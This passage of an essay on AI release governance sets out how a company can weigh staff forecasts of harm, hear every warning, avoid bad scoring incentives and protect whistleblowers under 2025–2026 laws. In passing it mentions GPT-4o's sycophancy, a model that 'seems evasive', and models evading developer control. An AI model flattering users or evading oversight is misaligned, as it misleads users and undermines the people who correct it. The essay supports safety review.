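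The threshold also depends on how much the delay would reduce the risk. If the delay would only halve it, the avoided loss is $10 million and the threshold rises to 30%, so only the simple average is high enough to justify waiting.

When the combined forecasts fall on both sides of the threshold, more evidence is usually worth more than better weights. A test that showed for certain whether the harm would occur would let the company delay only when it had to. If the risk is 10%, this would cost $0.3 million on average, compared with $2 million for launching without the test. The test would therefore be worth $1.7 million, and more than $2 million if the risk is 21% or 32%. Real tests are less conclusive, but one a tenth as valuable would still pay for several weeks of an engineer's time.

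### When the possible loss is large

A larger possible loss lowers the threshold:

| Loss avoided by a $3 million delay | Threshold |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 15% |
| $30 million | 10% |
| $60 million | 5% |
| $300 million | 1% |
| $3 billion | 0.1% |

Any weighted average of the three forecasts lies between Cleo's 5% and Ben's 80%. If the loss exceeds $60 million, every set of weights favors delay, so the company should discuss how large the loss could be and whether a delay would prevent it, rather than whose record is better.

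The rule is too easy to trigger when the possible loss is very large. Against a loss of $10 billion, the threshold for a $3 million delay is 0.03%, so anyone who describes a big enough catastrophe could stop every release, and no track record can show whether the true probability is 0.03% or 0.003%. The manager then has to judge from the reasons given whether there is a believable route from this model to that harm, and whether another month of work would close it, since a delay that doesn't reduce the risk avoids no loss.

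### The person and the evidence

Ben's record is a good reason to treat his 80% as 30%, but not to ignore a faulty log he found. Suppose he attaches a file showing that the monitoring software stopped recording for six hours during the final tests. Anyone can open the file, and his forecasting record doesn't affect whether it is genuine.

An engineer examines it and judges that such a gap is four times as likely if the update is dangerous as if it is safe. The company should then multiply the odds of harm by four, which raises 10% to 31%, 21% to 52% and 32% to 65%. All three now exceed the 15% threshold, so the weights no longer affect the decision.

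The factor of four is a judgment, and the engineer should make it without knowing who found the file. If Ana had already seen the gap when she said 10%, multiplying her odds by four counts the gap twice. And if Ben searched a thousand logs for something alarming, one odd file is much weaker evidence than if he had opened only one log.

A tester's track record matters more when others can't check the evidence independently. A manager who hears that a model "seems evasive", or that GPT-4o felt slightly off, has little to go on except how often the tester has been right. Even so, a vague remark can point to a missing test. When testers made the remark about GPT-4o, OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. A reviewer who asked the testers for examples might have noticed that this test was missing.

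### A minimum hearing

The company can reasonably use scores to decide which warnings to investigate first and for how long, but someone should look at every warning, whatever the score of the person who gave it.

One workable rule is that someone outside the launching team reads every warning within two working days, whoever wrote it, and spends at least two hours on it. The reviewer opens any attached files, asks the author what evidence would show the warning is right, and runs the relevant test that takes the least effort. The author gets a written answer with reasons. Whoever decides on the release sees a list of all the warnings, including those the reviewer has closed.

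After those two hours, the company ranks the remaining work by the expected loss it could avoid, using forecasts corrected for each person's record. Ben's warning stays in the queue, with its probability corrected from 80% to 30%. If the possible harm is catastrophic, the company should ignore scores when deciding how long to investigate, because nobody has a record of forecasting catastrophes.

California already requires something similar for the gravest dangers. Section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires large AI developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report such dangers internally. Developers must update the person who reported every month on the investigation, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. These duties apply whether or not the employee's earlier reports proved right. A company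 still needs shorter deadlines, because monthly updates are too slow for a release two weeks away.

The hearings are cheap. If staff file 20 warnings before each of eight releases a year and each hearing takes two hours, they total 320 hours a year, or $48,000 at $150 an hour. Catching one $20 million harm in time saves $17 million after subtracting the cost of the delay, so the hearings pay for themselves if once every 350 years they catch a harm of that size that the company would otherwise have missed.

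### The cost of false alarms

False alarms become expensive when they cause delays. Suppose the company faces 100 risks like this one, each with a true probability of 21%. Delaying every time costs $300 million, while launching every time costs $420 million on average. Delaying is the better choice, even though about 79 of the 100 delays prevent nothing. If the company judges its rule by how often a delay proved necessary, it will abandon a rule that was saving it money.

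People may also stop responding to warnings after too many false alarms. About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, and studies conflict on whether this makes people less likely to respond. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. But in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), a survey of about 4,000 residents of the southeastern states, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto found that the false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they took shelter, and that people had little idea what that rate was.

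Death counts are more objective evidence than survey answers, but areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. Staff at an AI company may well tire of false alarms faster than county residents do, since they know about every delay and lose work because of it.

Two habits should reduce the damage. The company can keep hearings quiet, so that the whole staff hears only the few warnings that might cause a delay. It can also announce the probability along with the delay. If nothing happens, an engineer who gave a 21% chance of harm loses less credibility than one who said "this update is dangerous", because colleagues were told that harm was unlikely.

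Reviewers may get tired too, since they read all the warnings that come to nothing. The company could occasionally add an old warning that proved right to the new ones, with the dates and names removed, and count how often reviewers spot the problem.

### How scoring changes what people write

Suppose a tester has an average Brier score of 0.05 over 20 forecasts. She then sees something that makes her think a serious harm is 40% likely. An honest forecast of 40% has an expected score of 0.24, which would worsen her average to about 0.06. She can protect her record by keeping quiet. For the same reason, people who choose their own questions will drift toward those with nearly certain answers.

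The company can remove most of this incentive by scoring each forecast on how much it improves on the base rate, and adding up the improvements instead of averaging them. If the base rate is 5%, her expected gain is (0.40 − 0.05)² = 0.1225 points if she forecasts 40%, and zero if she stays silent. But by her own estimate she has a 60% chance of losing 0.16 points and a 40% chance of gaining 0.54, so a cautious employee may still stay silent.

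Forgiving the losses would make things worse, because people who gained points for successful warnings and lost none for failed ones would score best by answering 100% to every question. It is safer to calculate personal scores only from the fixed questions that everyone on the panel answers, not from volunteered warnings. The company can still check how often volunteered warnings come true across the whole staff. It will receive more of these warnings, although it will learn less about who gives the best ones.

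Copying the group is harder to prevent. Someone who privately puts the risk at 30% but expects everyone else to say 5% has a reason to say 5% too, because she would stand out only if she were wrong alone. Hiding forecasts until everyone has entered theirs helps, though people may still agree on a number beforehand.

Managers can also bias the results without asking anyone to lie. Raising the threshold in Ines's flattery question from 60% of pairs to 80% would lower honest people's probabilities and make the update look safer. Following up only with worried respondents, which METR criticized in Anthropic's survey, has a similar effect. So the launching team should not write the questions. Each panel member should be able to propose one question per release, and the log should include the proposals that nobody adopted.

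The company should also tell staff that it will check how often their forecasts at each stated probability come true, and that it won't do this only after accidents. As Tichy points out, knowing this gives forecasters a reason to stay calibrated.

### Contests that reward only the winner

A prize for the best forecaster can undo the honesty that a proper scoring rule encourages. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two people who put an event at 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the first person wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

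Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results, described doing much the same. He modeled both the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

If the company averages only the forecasts of its five best forecasters, a person in sixth place who wants influence has a reason to make a bold guess in the hope of moving up. Weights that change gradually with the score, such as the shrunken ones described earlier, reduce that incentive.

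Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty the best strategy. Their remedy is a lottery in which better forecasts earn a better chance of winning. With *n* people and one question, a person's chance is

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others)

Here the score is 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better. The chances of winning are never negative and add up to 1. Because each person's chance rises in step with a proper score, nobody gains by misstating their belief. In the example, the person who believes 80% has an expected 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 80% and 49.4% if she reports 95%.

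Those figures also show the drawback that the lottery's result is almost random after one question. Witkowski and colleagues prove that with two people and one event, under mild technical conditions, no contest that keeps forecasters honest can pick the better one more often than this lottery does. When there are many questions, they hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. With enough questions, this almost certainly picks the best forecaster, but it guarantees honesty only if people believe that the answer to one question has no bearing on the others, and questions about the same model don't meet that condition.

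A company can avoid the problem by giving each person a small reward in proportion to their score instead of running a contest. This keeps the incentive to be honest, although small rewards attract less attention than one big prize and take more work to pay out.

A company needs honest individual forecasts to build track records. Witkowski and colleagues cite a finding by Lichtendahl and others that, under a common model of how people share information, a simple average is more accurate when forecasts are exaggerated than when they are honest. Exaggeration pushes the average toward the extremes, but the company can make that adjustment itself using honest forecasts.

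### Retaliation and lawsuits

A written warning can put its author at risk. In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, sued the company for retaliation. Kim says a co-founder fired him just before he was due to give the company's leaders a presentation on AI safety (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). xAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. OpenAI fired a safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

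Outsiders can't tell who is right in either dispute. A dated log would at least record what the employee warned about, when, and who read it. But adding scores to the log would give managers a neutral-looking reason to push someone out. California law requires an employee to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A poor forecasting score could become one of those reasons. Before it scores anyone, the company should ban managers in writing from using scores in appraisals, promotions and dismissals.

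Recorded probabilities can hurt the company as well. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes statements by the companies' executives as evidence that they know the danger. One is Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of roughly a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

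An entry in a safety log could be far more damaging than a remark in an interview. If an employee gives a specific harm a 40% chance, and the company ships anyway and the harm follows, the victims' lawyers will have a dated document showing that the company knew of the risk. The company's own lawyers may therefore want staff to write less. But the log can also show that a reviewer took the warning seriously, ran a test and had good reasons to close it. A company that holds proper hearings has more to gain from the record than one that leaves warnings unread. Deleting awkward entries is risky, because US courts can punish a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit.

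### Legal protection for AI staff in 2026

California's SB 53, adopted in September 2025, protects people who warn of AI catastrophes. It covers warnings of a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The danger must also be one the law lists, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or evades its developer's control.

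The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several gaps in the law. The protection for warnings of catastrophe covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, and it is unclear how many people that includes. It excludes contractors, who often do safety testing. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, although the employee can also sue for damages. An employee needs only "good faith" to use the anonymous channel but needs "reasonable cause" to be protected against retaliation, so someone who reports an honest hunch could have no claim under this section of the law if the company finds out who they are.

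The threshold leaves most entries in a safety log unprotected. Ines's warning about flattery falls far below it. Even an employee who warned of mass deaths might not be protected if they put the chance at 2%, since the company's lawyers could argue that so low a number was not reasonable cause. California does protect any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, including a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework.

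Illinois will become the third state with such a law. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it in July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Its whistleblower rules start on January 1, 2027, a year before its audit requirements (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Federal law protects private employees who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, but it generally doesn't cover AI safety warnings. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" without California's 50-victim threshold. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for the act in mid-October.

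The bill would also cover contractors and give employees who win their case double back pay. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but object to wording that protects employees only when the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger. An employer could then cite any response, however superficial, as a defense. A minimum hearing could be used the same way if reviewers don't seriously examine the warning, which is another reason to record what they tested and found.

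Since August 2, 2026, the European Union has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act against retaliation, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Like most US whistleblower laws, this covers reports that a company has broken a rule. An employee who thinks a lawful release is a bad idea still depends largely on the employer's promises.

### Named, pseudonymous and sealed records

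Since the law protects few forecasts, it matters who can connect a forecast to its author. A company has three main options:

| Type of record | What managers see | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | Everyone's forecasts and reasons | They can question the author directly | People who fear for their careers write safe numbers |
| Pseudonymous | Forecasts and track records under code names | The company can weight people without knowing who they are | In a small team, the reasons may give the author away |
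| Sealed | Only the combined forecast until a set date | No manager can press an individual before the launch | Nobody can ask why one forecast is far from the rest |

If staff use code names, someone outside the management line, such as an outside auditor, needs to keep the record of who is behind each name. Staff can still answer follow-up questions under a code name. The EU's reporting tool for the AI Act lets people receive updates and answer questions while staying anonymous, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. But the details in a warning can still help identify its author, for example if it mentions a test log that only three people have opened.

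An employee who trusts nobody with her forecast can seal it herself. She adds a long random string to it and runs the text through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. She posts the code. When she later reveals the text, anyone can check that it produces the same code. Without the random string, a colleague could hash the forecast with every probability from 0% to 100% until one matched her code. The company should allow each person only one sealed forecast per question and require everyone to reveal theirs. Otherwise someone could seal both 5% and 95% and reveal whichever did better.

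Code names work best for the fixed questions, where the company needs a track record but has little need to interview anyone. People who volunteer warnings should be able to choose between a real name, a code name and full anonymity. The reviewer should get any evidence in a warning at once, even if the probability stays sealed. The company can't rely on any of these arrangements to keep a forecast from a court.

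### A version to start with

A safety team of 12 could begin by answering five fixed questions before each release. Someone outside the launching team writes the questions, and everyone answers under a code name before seeing anyone else's forecast. At 20 minutes per person and eight releases a year, answering takes the team 32 hours in total. Anyone can add a warning at any time, and every warning gets the two-hour hearing.

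Before seeing the forecasts, the manager who decides on the release writes down the cost of a delay, the loss a delay might avoid and the resulting threshold for delaying. The manager then gets the median forecast, the range and the list of warnings, and records the reasons for the decision. The company does not publish a ranking of forecasters or give prizes.

The team should not use performance weights in the first year. Each person will make only 40 forecasts in that time, five for each of eight releases, and those forecasts are not independent. At the end of the year, the team can set weights using the first four releases and test them on the other four. If the weighted forecast doesn't clearly beat the median, the team should keep using the median. Before the year ends, it can start correcting for people whose forecasts are consistently far too high or too low.

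The clearest sign of failure would be fewer warnings while incidents continue at the same rate. The team should then ask departing employees, who have less to lose, whether they had concerns they never logged. Other possible signs are warnings that arrive through the anonymous legal channel but never appear in the log, and forecasts that cluster more and more closely around the base rate. If reviewers close every warning within minutes and in the same words, the hearings have become a formality. If a year passes without any warning leading to an extra test, a changed safeguard or a delay, staff will probably notice before managers do.
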